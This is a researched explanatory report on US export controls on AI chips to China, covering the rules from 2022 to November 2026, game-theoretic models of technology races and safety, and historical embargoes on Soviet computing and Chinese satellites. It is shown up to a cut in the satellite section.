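# Effects of AI chip export controls on the US–China AI race and on mutual trust

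## The controls and the two claims about them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Companies use these chips in data centres to train and run AI models. The restrictions are export controls, which forbid sellers to ship listed items to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. People concerned with AI safety disagree about the controls, which could ease competition between the two countries or intensify it.

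### Why chips matter and who makes them

To train a model, a developer adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's output fits the training examples. To run it, the developer puts new input through the same parameters. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first built to draw images, can do far more of these multiplications at once than an ordinary processor. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how the American company Nvidia turned GPUs into AI hardware. In 2017 Nvidia added units that do little except multiply and add small blocks of numbers, and the 16-bit computing power of its data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years up to 2025.

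The computing power that large models need has doubled faster, every 6 to 10 months. At a middle value of eight months, demand grows about 23-fold over three years while a single chip's performance grows about fourfold, so a developer needs roughly five times as many chips, or much longer training runs. This is why the supply of chips matters as well as their quality, and why people in the field speak of compute, the total computing power available to a developer.

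Few companies can supply any one stage of production. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and its American rival AMD is well behind. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that use light to print the finest circuits onto silicon wafers. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). ASML has never sold one of these to China, and Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Names for generations of chipmaking, such as "7-nanometre", indicate how densely a factory can pack a chip, not a measured length.

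Memory is another chokepoint. A fast processor sits idle if data reach it slowly, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory speed and size doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half the pace of computing power. The best remedy so far is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Almost all of it comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron. If China is cut off from all of these suppliers, it has to replace each of them, and the weakest replacement limits how many chips it can make.

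### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

On 7 October 2022, BIS began to require licences to send China the fastest AI chips or the tools its factories could use to make logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such logic chips.

Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the links between its chips, since link speed was one of the tests in the 2022 rule. On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced that test with performance density, which is computing power relative to chip area. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through third countries.

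In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) targeted the supply chain. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened US authority over goods that foreign companies make with US technology. The same package added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The most ambitious rule was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) described three groups of countries under the rule: close allies with almost free access, a middle group with national caps, and China and other arms-embargoed states with no access. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the rule was never enforced.

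The administration then tightened its controls on China itself before loosening them. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits, and in July it let them resume. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the far stronger H200 in return for a 25% fee.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse a licence, but it now decides case by case for the H200 and weaker chips. iTnews' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* reported that an outside laboratory must test the chips, China may receive no more than half the number that American customers buy, and the buyers may not use them for military purposes. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate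 that a loosening of this kind cuts the performance gap between restricted and permitted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

### The rule of November 2026 and the bills in Congress

All of these rules governed where a chip went and who received it, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chip in someone else's data centre. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He added that Malaysia had taken on about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

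On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against this kind of remote access, and it took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", after an executive order changed the official vocabulary, but the chips are the same.

Under its main provision, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score on this measure is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of about 15,800. The threshold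 is therefore roughly 750 chips, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats this figure from TechCrunch.

Operators cannot easily evade the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS adds up capacity across linked data centres, and that a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive needs authorisation at that point. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the requirement also covers renting to a non-Chinese firm that trains models for a Chinese one. An operator that already served Chinese companies above the threshold has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue.

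These restrictions stop short of a ban, since BIS will judge each application on its merits. BIS also exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or videos for users, if the supplier files a report. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. Apparently, ByteDance could rent chips abroad to rank videos in its feeds without a licence, but above the threshold it would need one to train a chatbot.

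A second provision requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. The exemption does not apply to the data-centre provision, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can bring in chips without a licence but cannot freely rent large numbers of them to a Chinese customer. The rule also tightens the terms on which foreign factories may make advanced chips for Chinese designers, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the rule.

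Congress may soon tighten the controls. In early December 2026 its leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence authorisation act, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months, and includes provisions on remote access. The Match Act would restrict the chipmaking tools that ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron may sell to China, after a period of negotiation with allied governments. None of the three is law yet, though Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. Nvidia has told investors that it no longer sells the H200 to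 China.

### Two causal chains

The first claim is that denying China chips makes the race safer. With fewer chips, Chinese developers have less compute, so they train weaker models, or equally good ones later, and serve fewer users. The American lead, usually measured in months, therefore widens or at least lasts longer. A developer with a comfortable lead can use some of that time for testing and safeguards without being overtaken, and a rival far behind has less to gain from rushing recklessly.

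Official reasoning supports the early links of this chain. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), BIS's main concern in October 2023 was to keep American leadership in AI. BIS's November 2026 rule lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation as the dangers of Chinese access. The last link is that the extra months will be spent on safety, but nothing in the licensing rules requires this. A government that wants a lead for military reasons may well use it to pull further ahead, and a company may use it to win customers.

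The second claim is that denying China AI chips makes the race worse. On this view, the Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to hold the country down, and it spends heavily on domestic chips so that no foreign government can restrict its supply again. Chinese developers hide what hardware they have and how they got it, and officials come to suspect that any American offer to cooperate on safety is another way to slow China. Each side then knows less about the other, expects worse of it, and races harder.

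Chinese officials do speak of containment. The day after BIS released the November rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of using export controls to suppress Chinese high-tech industry and promised "necessary steps" in response, NDTV Profit reported, citing the state news agency Xinhua. The self-reliance link also has supporters in Washington. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, argued for H200 sales, saying that American chips discourage Huawei and other Chinese competitors from redoubling their efforts to catch up. His argument relies only on the commercial part of the chain and doesn't involve trust. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, drew on the first claim in response, saying that the rule could let in about 2 million chips, with as much computing power as a typical leading American AI company owned at the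 time.

Sacks and Khan could both be right about the facts they cite. Chip sales could add to Chinese compute this year and weaken the market for Chinese chips over the next ten years. Likewise, controls might widen the American lead for a few years and then narrow it, or widen it while destroying trust. The dispute therefore depends on whether the steps in each claim hold. The first claim fails if Chinese developers obtain compute by other routes or learn to manage with less, or if the United States does not slow down when it is ahead. The second fails if Beijing would have sought its own chips and kept its secrets anyway, or if its distrust comes mainly from other quarrels, such as tariffs and Taiwan.

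### Race intensity and mutual trust

Both chains end in things that nobody can measure directly. Race intensity is how far each side speeds up, spends more or cuts safety work because of what it expects the other to do. A company's heavy spending on data centres to meet customer demand therefore does not count as racing China. Mutual trust is each side's expectation that the other will not exploit its restraint or openness. It can be low while relations are polite, and two governments that dislike each other can still trust a particular arrangement if they can check it.

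What an observer can record are outward signs, and each of them can move for reasons unrelated to the rivalry.

| Concept | Sign | What to look for | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race intensity | Spending | State chip funds, company investment in data centres | Customer demand, cheap capital |
| Race intensity | Pace | Time between model releases, growth of training runs | New methods, competition at home |
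| Race intensity | Safety effort | Testing before release, safety staff, delayed launches | Regulation, accidents, publicity |
| Race intensity | Official urgency | Speeches, plans and laws that present AI as a contest | Elections, budget battles |
| Mutual trust | Talks held | Meetings on AI, their level and regularity | A trade deal that needs a friendly setting |
| Mutual trust | Information shared | Warnings of accidents, published test results | Commercial reasons to publish |
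| Mutual trust | Verification accepted | Consent to inspections or to chips that report their location | Pressure from a stronger party |

The last sign, letting the other side check one's conduct, is the hardest to fake because it requires a government to give something up. It can still be misread. If Congress required location trackers on chips sold abroad, the trackers would verify where the chips are, but buyers with no other source of such chips would not be showing trust by accepting them.

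### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls depends on how far Chinese models would trail American ones if China could buy any chip it wanted, which no one can observe. Suppose that Chinese models now trail by eight months. If they would have trailed by four months without the controls, the controls have doubled the American lead. If they would have trailed by twelve, because Chinese firms would have kept buying from Nvidia and neglected their own engineering, the controls have backfired.

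Comparing the years before and after October 2022 does not isolate the controls' effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first rule, and set off a worldwide rush of investment that would have raised Chinese spending under any export policy. Beijing had already set out to reduce its dependence on foreign chips in its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan. BIS also tightened the rules in 2023 partly because Chinese buyers had found ways around them, so strict rules and strong Chinese progress can appear together without one causing the other.

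The controls have also been unstable and incomplete. The H20 chip went from legal to blocked and back to legal within four months, and remote access to chips stayed largely open until November 2026. Outcomes up to that date are therefore weak evidence of what strict, stable controls would do.

No one can observe what China would have done without the controls, so each research method relies on a substitute. A formal model derives one from assumptions about what the two sides want. Historical comparison uses another country in another decade. A statistical study can compare Chinese firms that the controls hit with firms that they spared. This is closer to an experiment, but the spared firms may depend on subsidies that the controls provoked, and a comparison between companies is weak evidence of how two governments regard each other. Official statements address that question directly, but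 a foreign ministry that wants the controls lifted has reason to call them hostile whatever its officials privately believe.

If the second claim is even partly true, the controls would also make their own effects harder to measure. Companies that fear new restrictions have reason to conceal their chips, their suppliers and the cost of their training runs. Researchers would then have less reliable figures for judging the controls, and a Chinese developer that appeared short of compute might only be concealing what it had.

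## What models of technology races predict

Supporters of the controls expect a wider American lead, and critics expect each country to become more afraid of the other's success. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts both effects into one formula. In its simple model of a technology race, teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. The model includes only capabilities and preferences, not countries or chips, and was published nine years before the first chip rule.

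### The lead divided by enmity

Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity, ranging from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster).

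Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by going below s − Δ, so its own AI would work with a probability of at most s − Δ. If the laggard stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the laggard. Overtaking therefore pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s

Subtracting s from both sides gives −Δ > −es, or s > Δ/e. The leader can be as careful as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, before the laggard has a reason to cut corners and pass it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but justify it in words rather than algebra.

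The lead and the safety level share a scale, so Δ = 0.2 means the lead is a fifth of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. For example, if full precautions would delay a developer by 20 months, Δ = 0.2 is a lead of four months. For the same four-month lead, Δ would be much larger if precautions caused little delay.

Suppose that the race starts with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, and that controls then change one or both.

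| Case | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Controls double the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Controls double the lead and enmity | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Controls double enmity and the laggard catches back up | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Controls raise the leader's safety only if they increase the lead by a larger factor than they increase enmity. The numbers are invented, and the last two rows are extreme because they double enmity from 0.5 to the top of its scale. If enmity rose only to 0.6, the leader's safety level would be 0.67 after its lead doubled, well above 0.4. Once the lead is as large as enmity, the leader can already be completely safe, so widening the lead further adds no safety.

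The formula can't settle the dispute, since nobody knows the value of e, the level of enmity, or how far chip controls have moved it. To argue that the controls make AI development safer or more dangerous, either side needs evidence about both whether they slowed China and whether they angered Beijing. Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technologies and merging projects, all of which are harder to combine with an export ban.

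### Secrecy and luck

So far both teams have known each other's strength. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when neither knows even that. They drew capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity (e) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
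|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 82% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 80% | 87% | 87% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but no developer can choose it, so the comparison that matters for export controls is between the last two columns. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner will have taken risks only when both teams are weak. When both teams know everything, they take risks whenever they are close in capability, however strong they are. Secrecy is therefore safer when skill counts for a lot, while openness is safer when skill counts for little and enmity is moderate.

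By hiding their chips, Chinese companies could thus make the race slightly safer. In the first row, concealment lowers the chance of disaster from 23% to 19%. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. If concealment also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would be 33%, higher than with full openness at the original enmity. The formulas assume that both teams know equally little about each other, so they don't cover races where one side hides much more than the other.

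In this model the higher score always wins. Research also involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the lower-scoring side sometimes win. Their parameter m sets how decisive the race is. A side whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, the 2013 result, and the laggard's approaches (1 − e) times that level. For lower values of m they found no simple formula, so equal increases in lead and enmity need not cancel exactly. More enmity still never makes either side more careful.

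More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a little corner-cutting is more likely to win them. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In one worked example, the order switches at m = 6, where m measures decisiveness. A race is likely to be decisive when states understand clearly how resources turn into results. If Washington is right that more compute reliably produces better AI, the US–China race is probably more decisive than most, which makes it riskier overall but makes mutual secrecy less harmful.

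Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40, yet by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. In the opposite case, South Africa secretly built nuclear weapons from the 1970s without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it, but the missile race does show how a government that cannot see its rival's arsenal may overestimate it and race to catch up.

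In some models, the losing state also affects safety, because it may run dangerous tests during the race. Each side then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, and both become less careful. This assumption probably fits AI better than one in which only the winner can cause an accident, and it means that slowing China would not remove the risk from Chinese systems.

### A laggard that can still gamble

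Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a wider lead can make a race more dangerous even when enmity stays the same. In the 2013 formula, it never does. Their race runs over many rounds. In each round, a state may learn more about the technology by chance, and then decides whether to wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster.

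A gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology still has a decent chance of success. The laggard expects to lose if it waits, so it deploys what it has before learning to use it safely. The leader may take more risks in response, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the overall risk falls. If enmity is only moderate or the laggard's technology is too weak, the laggard waits and a gap is safer than a tie. The risk is often lowest when the laggard has almost no chance.

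This result implies that partial chip controls could be worse than either free trade or a complete cut-off. A China that trails somewhat but can still train useful models resembles the dangerous laggard, especially if the controls also raise enmity. Stafford and colleagues caution against drawing general advice from the result about widening or narrowing gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity directly may be better. They also compared only the safest outcome that the players could settle on in each situation, and real governments may do worse.

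In this model too, better safety methods can raise the overall risk of disaster by tempting states to deploy the technology sooner. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Just above that, the laggard can hold back, and the overall risk drops. Safety improvements tempt states less at high enmity, where they are already willing to deploy. The case for sharing safety research with a rival is therefore strongest when relations are bad, which is also when sharing is politically hardest.

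In all of these models, losing to a rival is no worse than a disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. In their model, the harm from a disaster can be much greater than the benefit of any victory. Two states each decide whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

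If both states fear a disaster enough, both pause. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. With a larger gap, the leader may pause while the laggard races. This complicates the argument that a lead gives a state time to work on safety, because the leader's pause gives the laggard a chance to overtake it. In a further range of cases, each state pauses only if it can be sure that the other will too, so the outcome depends on mutual trust. Trust has no effect in the 2013 model, where the teams' preferences and capabilities determine the outcome.

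### Distrust and the fear of being cut off

States distrust each other partly because of what political scientists call the security dilemma. One state acts to protect itself, a rival sees this as a threat and responds, and the first state treats the response as proof that it was right to worry. Both can end up less secure even if neither wanted a contest. Restrictions on chips can easily be misread in this way because the same processors can train a shopping assistant or a tool for cyberattacks, so a rule meant to stop the cyberattack tool also blocks the shopping assistant.

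Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that superintelligence could make the dilemma intense, because the first country to build it might gain a decisive advantage and because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. They doubt that the spiral has fully begun. In their view, China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and the decision to allow H200 sales suggests that Washington isn't racing consistently either. But they worry that China may start racing if it comes to believe American talk of a race.

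In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd starts from the problem that a state cannot tell whether its rival wants to cooperate or to exploit it. Suppose that, compared with racing, holding back gains a government 1 if its rival also holds back and loses it 2 if the rival races. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back is the better choice when p − 2(1 − p) is above zero, so p must exceed two thirds. Below that level, two governments that both prefer mutual restraint will still race.

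Promises do little to raise p, because a state that plans to cheat can make the same ones as a state that does not. Kydd proposes a costly signal, which is a concession that a trustworthy state would be willing to make but a state with hostile plans would find too damaging. The concession must also be small enough that the state making it survives if it has misjudged its rival. One of his cases is the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union cut its forces in Europe without waiting for equal American cuts.

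By this standard, approving H200 sales for a 25% fee is a weak signal of goodwill, since the United States earns money from it and can reverse it. A Chinese promise to use the chips only for civilian work would be just as weak without inspections. Export controls cost American companies money, which makes them a credible signal that the United States will accept losses to hold China back.

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) is more relevant to the effect of the controls. He argues that trade makes a dependent country more peaceful only if it expects the trade to continue. If it expects others to cut it off from something vital, it expects to decline and becomes more willing to use force or coercion while it is still strong. His best-known example is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after losing access to American oil.

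On this account, the number of chips China expects to be able to buy in five years matters more than the number it can buy today. After the reversals over the H20, a Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that any approval is temporary. Looser controls might then add to Chinese compute without restoring the expectation of trade that is supposed to calm relations. The comparison with oil is limited, though, because Japan could not make oil at home, whereas China can try to make chips. Fear of a cut-off may therefore lead to subsidies and stockpiles long before it leads to aggression.

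### Sabotage of a decisive lead

In the 2013 model, a laggard can cut corners on safety or accept defeat, but it cannot attack the leader's project. Yet a state that greatly fears defeat would have little to lose by attacking. For example, at an enmity of 0.9, a laggard facing a perfectly safe leader can expect a payoff of only 0.1.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a country facing a rival's decisive lead in AI would consider sabotage. It might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and could escalate to physical strikes on data centres. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the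 leading AI powers. If they are right, a country that used chip controls to pursue outright dominance could lose its lead to an attack before it had time to use that lead to improve safety.

They also think the threat could keep the peace, because neither side would dare to rush for dominance. To preserve this balance, they recommend clear warnings about what would trigger an attack, and enough transparency for each side to see how the other uses its data centres. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a stand-off is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can sabotage them. Controls that lead people to hide chips would make the projects harder to see. A government might then miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

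Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would go so far, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a large programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Better computer security would not necessarily reduce the risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), raise the possibility that developers will use AI to block cyberattacks reliably. A rival determined to stop them would then have only open attacks left, which are far more likely to start a war.

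The sabotage argument applies when a country has a decisive lead or is believed to be close to one. A lead of a few months in commercial chatbots does not give a rival reason to bomb a data centre. Theft may also be easier than sabotage, because espionage can erase a substantial part of a lead without capturing a whole model, as *Against racing to AGI* notes.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, but several companies compete at the frontier in each country. Armstrong and colleagues allowed for more teams and found that extra competitors make a race with known capabilities more dangerous. With µ at 0.4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 73% with two teams to 87% with five. Their Δ is the gap between the top two teams, even if both are from the same country.

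Suppose an American company leads a Chinese rival by 0.2 with enmity of 0.5, and an American rival by 0.1 with enmity of 0.2. By the same inequality, the Chinese rival limits the leader's safety to 0.4 and the American rival limits it to 0.5. Chip controls that double the lead over the Chinese rival raise that rival's limit to 0.8, but the leader still can't go above 0.5 without tempting its American rival to pass it. The controls therefore raise the leader's maximum safety by only 0.1, instead of 0.4, unless something also restrains competition at home.

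The models also leave out domestic politics. They give each player a fixed level of enmity, but Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China comes from the American technology industry. Enmity can therefore rise in Washington without any change in Chinese behaviour, and export controls may be a result of enmity as much as a cause. The models also assume that the player who fears the rival is the one who chooses the safety level. In the United States, the fear is largely the government's, while private companies make most of the decisions about testing and release.

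The most serious omission in these models is the effect of the controls on the lead itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat each state's capability and budget as given, on the grounds that such races are too short for a state to expand its resources much. Export controls have now lasted four years, long enough for China to build factories and for its engineers to change how they train models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) comes closer to addressing this problem because it examines how quickly a follower can erase a lead. A follower catches up faster if it relies little on diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances. If controls push Chinese developers to rely on their own research, each month of American lead may take less time to erase than before.

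Controls could also make the race safer for a few years but more dangerous afterwards, if the enmity they add outlasts the lead. If controls double a lead of 0.2 and raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.7, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.57. If Chinese chips later bring the lead back to 0.2 while enmity stays at 0.7, safety falls to 0.29, below its level before the controls.

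## Earlier cases of technology denial

In the last example, controls made the race safer only until China had its own chips. Earlier embargoes give some idea of how long a rival takes to replace what it can no longer buy, and whether it becomes more secretive or breaks off talks in the meantime. The United States has used technology denial, which means withholding a technology to slow a rival, against Soviet computing, Chinese satellites and Chinese supercomputers.

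### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran a joint embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Members met in Paris to agree on lists of goods, including computers, whose sale to the Soviet bloc they would restrict.

The Soviet Union fell far behind in computing. *Safeguarding Détente*, an article by the historian Mario Daniels reprinted by the German academic exchange service (DAAD, 2024), cites CIA figures on the gap. In 1970, Soviet factories built about 800 computers and American companies built 16,000. The American CDC 6600 was up to 46 times as fast as the largest Soviet machine.

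The Soviet Union caused much of this lag itself. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, notes that in 1951 the country had the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe. But its engineers favoured analogue machines, which suited scientific calculation better than record-keeping, and its military did not press hard for better computers. The government restricted specialists' travel, so they learned about Western computers mostly from journals. Planners rewarded factories for the number of processors they built, whether or not customers could use them. At one agricultural institute in Uzbekistan, the computers ran for three hours a day instead of the standard fifteen, and one kept overheating because its room had no air conditioning.

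Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) concluded in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, written for the Hoover Institution, that a country's own organisation affects its rate of innovation more than trade restrictions do. The Soviet technology gap persisted after Washington loosened its controls in 1969 and after it tightened them ten years later, and the studies they reviewed had found no substantial evidence of a large effect from the controls. This evidence is limited because the largest computers needed special permission even in the looser years, so it doesn't show what the Soviet economy would have done with free access to them.

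Officials at the time thought the controls were more effective. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the head of the Pentagon's export control effort estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within a decade. Both estimates come from a department that favoured strict controls. The second shows how badly the embargo leaked, but it also suggests that the lead had depended partly on keeping goods out, since it shrank when they got through. Cappiello argues in *Minding the Gap* that Western controls and the Soviet policies they prompted together widened the gap far more than anyone had expected.

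The main Soviet substitute was Ryad, a family of computers copied from IBM's System/360. Moscow and its allies turned to it after a home-grown family failed. Ryad gave the bloc several thousand fairly compatible machines, but Goodman thought it left Soviet engineers with little choice except to wait for the next Western design before taking their own next step.

Chinese companies are much better at using foreign technology than Soviet ones were. Levin and colleagues accept this, although they think China shares some Soviet weaknesses, such as poor links between universities and businesses. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points to China's 80% share of world solar-cell exports and suggests that chip controls may even be speeding up Chinese innovation. But because Chinese companies would use the chips well, they lose more with each one they can't buy, even if they find a replacement sooner. The Soviet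 Union lost little when it couldn't buy computers that it would have left idle.

### Inspectors in Soviet computer rooms

The Soviet Union was already secretive before the embargo, and its spying did not fall when trade opened up. Goodman wrote in 1979, after a decade of growing Soviet contact with the West, that Soviet covert efforts to acquire computer technology had never been more extensive.

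More surprisingly, the controls gave Washington leverage in talks. Moscow badly wanted large computers, so Washington could attach conditions to their sale. In 1971 President Nixon let a British company sell one to a physics institute at Serpukhov, provided that Western specialists could check how the institute used it. A secret 1974 directive made such checks standard for the largest machines. Conditions varied but could include monthly inspections, resident Western engineers, limits on spare parts, and complete records of the computer's work for American intelligence to analyse. Daniels notes that the Soviet Union accepted these conditions from the start, yet refused to let international nuclear inspectors onto its territory until 1986.

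Soviet consent to inspections is the best evidence from the three cases that denial can lead to verification. The embargo had to allow exceptions, because a buyer with no hope of a licence would have had no reason to admit inspectors. The Soviets also had no good alternative, so their consent showed need more than trust, though Daniels thinks the rules did create a little trust.

Inspectors could check only what an exported computer did. One licence covered an IBM machine for the Kama River truck plant, and Soviet units that invaded Afghanistan later used trucks from that plant, which could happen without anyone misusing the computer. American critics also feared that the sales were passing on know-how that no inspector could take back. The sales had stopped by the end of the 1970s.

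The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in December 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, despite CoCom's embargo on technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Earlier that year, there had been a scandal over Toshiba and a Norwegian company, which had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union machinery for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom was by then almost forty years old, and neither side had to treat the embargo as a new insult.

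### Satellites after 1999

In the 1990s Chinese rockets launched American-built satellites. One of the rockets crashed in February 1996 with a satellite made by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted an independent review before the next launch, and engineers from Loral and its competitor Hughes took part. Members of Congress accused the companies of helping China improve its missiles. In March 1999 a new law moved commercial satellites and their parts onto the State Department's list of munitions, which China could not buy. Loral later paid $20 million to settle the government's claims, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, paid $32 million.

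The companies got into trouble for helping a rival prevent accidents. An engineer who explains why a rocket failed also explains how to build a better one, so strict controls on know-how can easily block safety advice. Combining chip controls with joint work on AI safety would require a more careful distinction between safety advice and restricted know-how.

China's commercial launch business suffered at once. Loral had built the Chinasat 8 satellite for a Chinese customer but never got permission to deliver it. China's rockets carried no foreign-built communications satellite between mid-1999 and April 2005. But the state space programme continued, and it put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003.

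The first replacement came from the French company Alcatel, which built satellites marketed as free of American parts. The 2005 launch carried one of these. China also developed its own large communications satellite and sold one to Nigeria. That satellite went into orbit in May 2007 and lost power after 18 months. China replaced it and went on to sell satellites to Venezuela, Pakistan, Bolivia and others.

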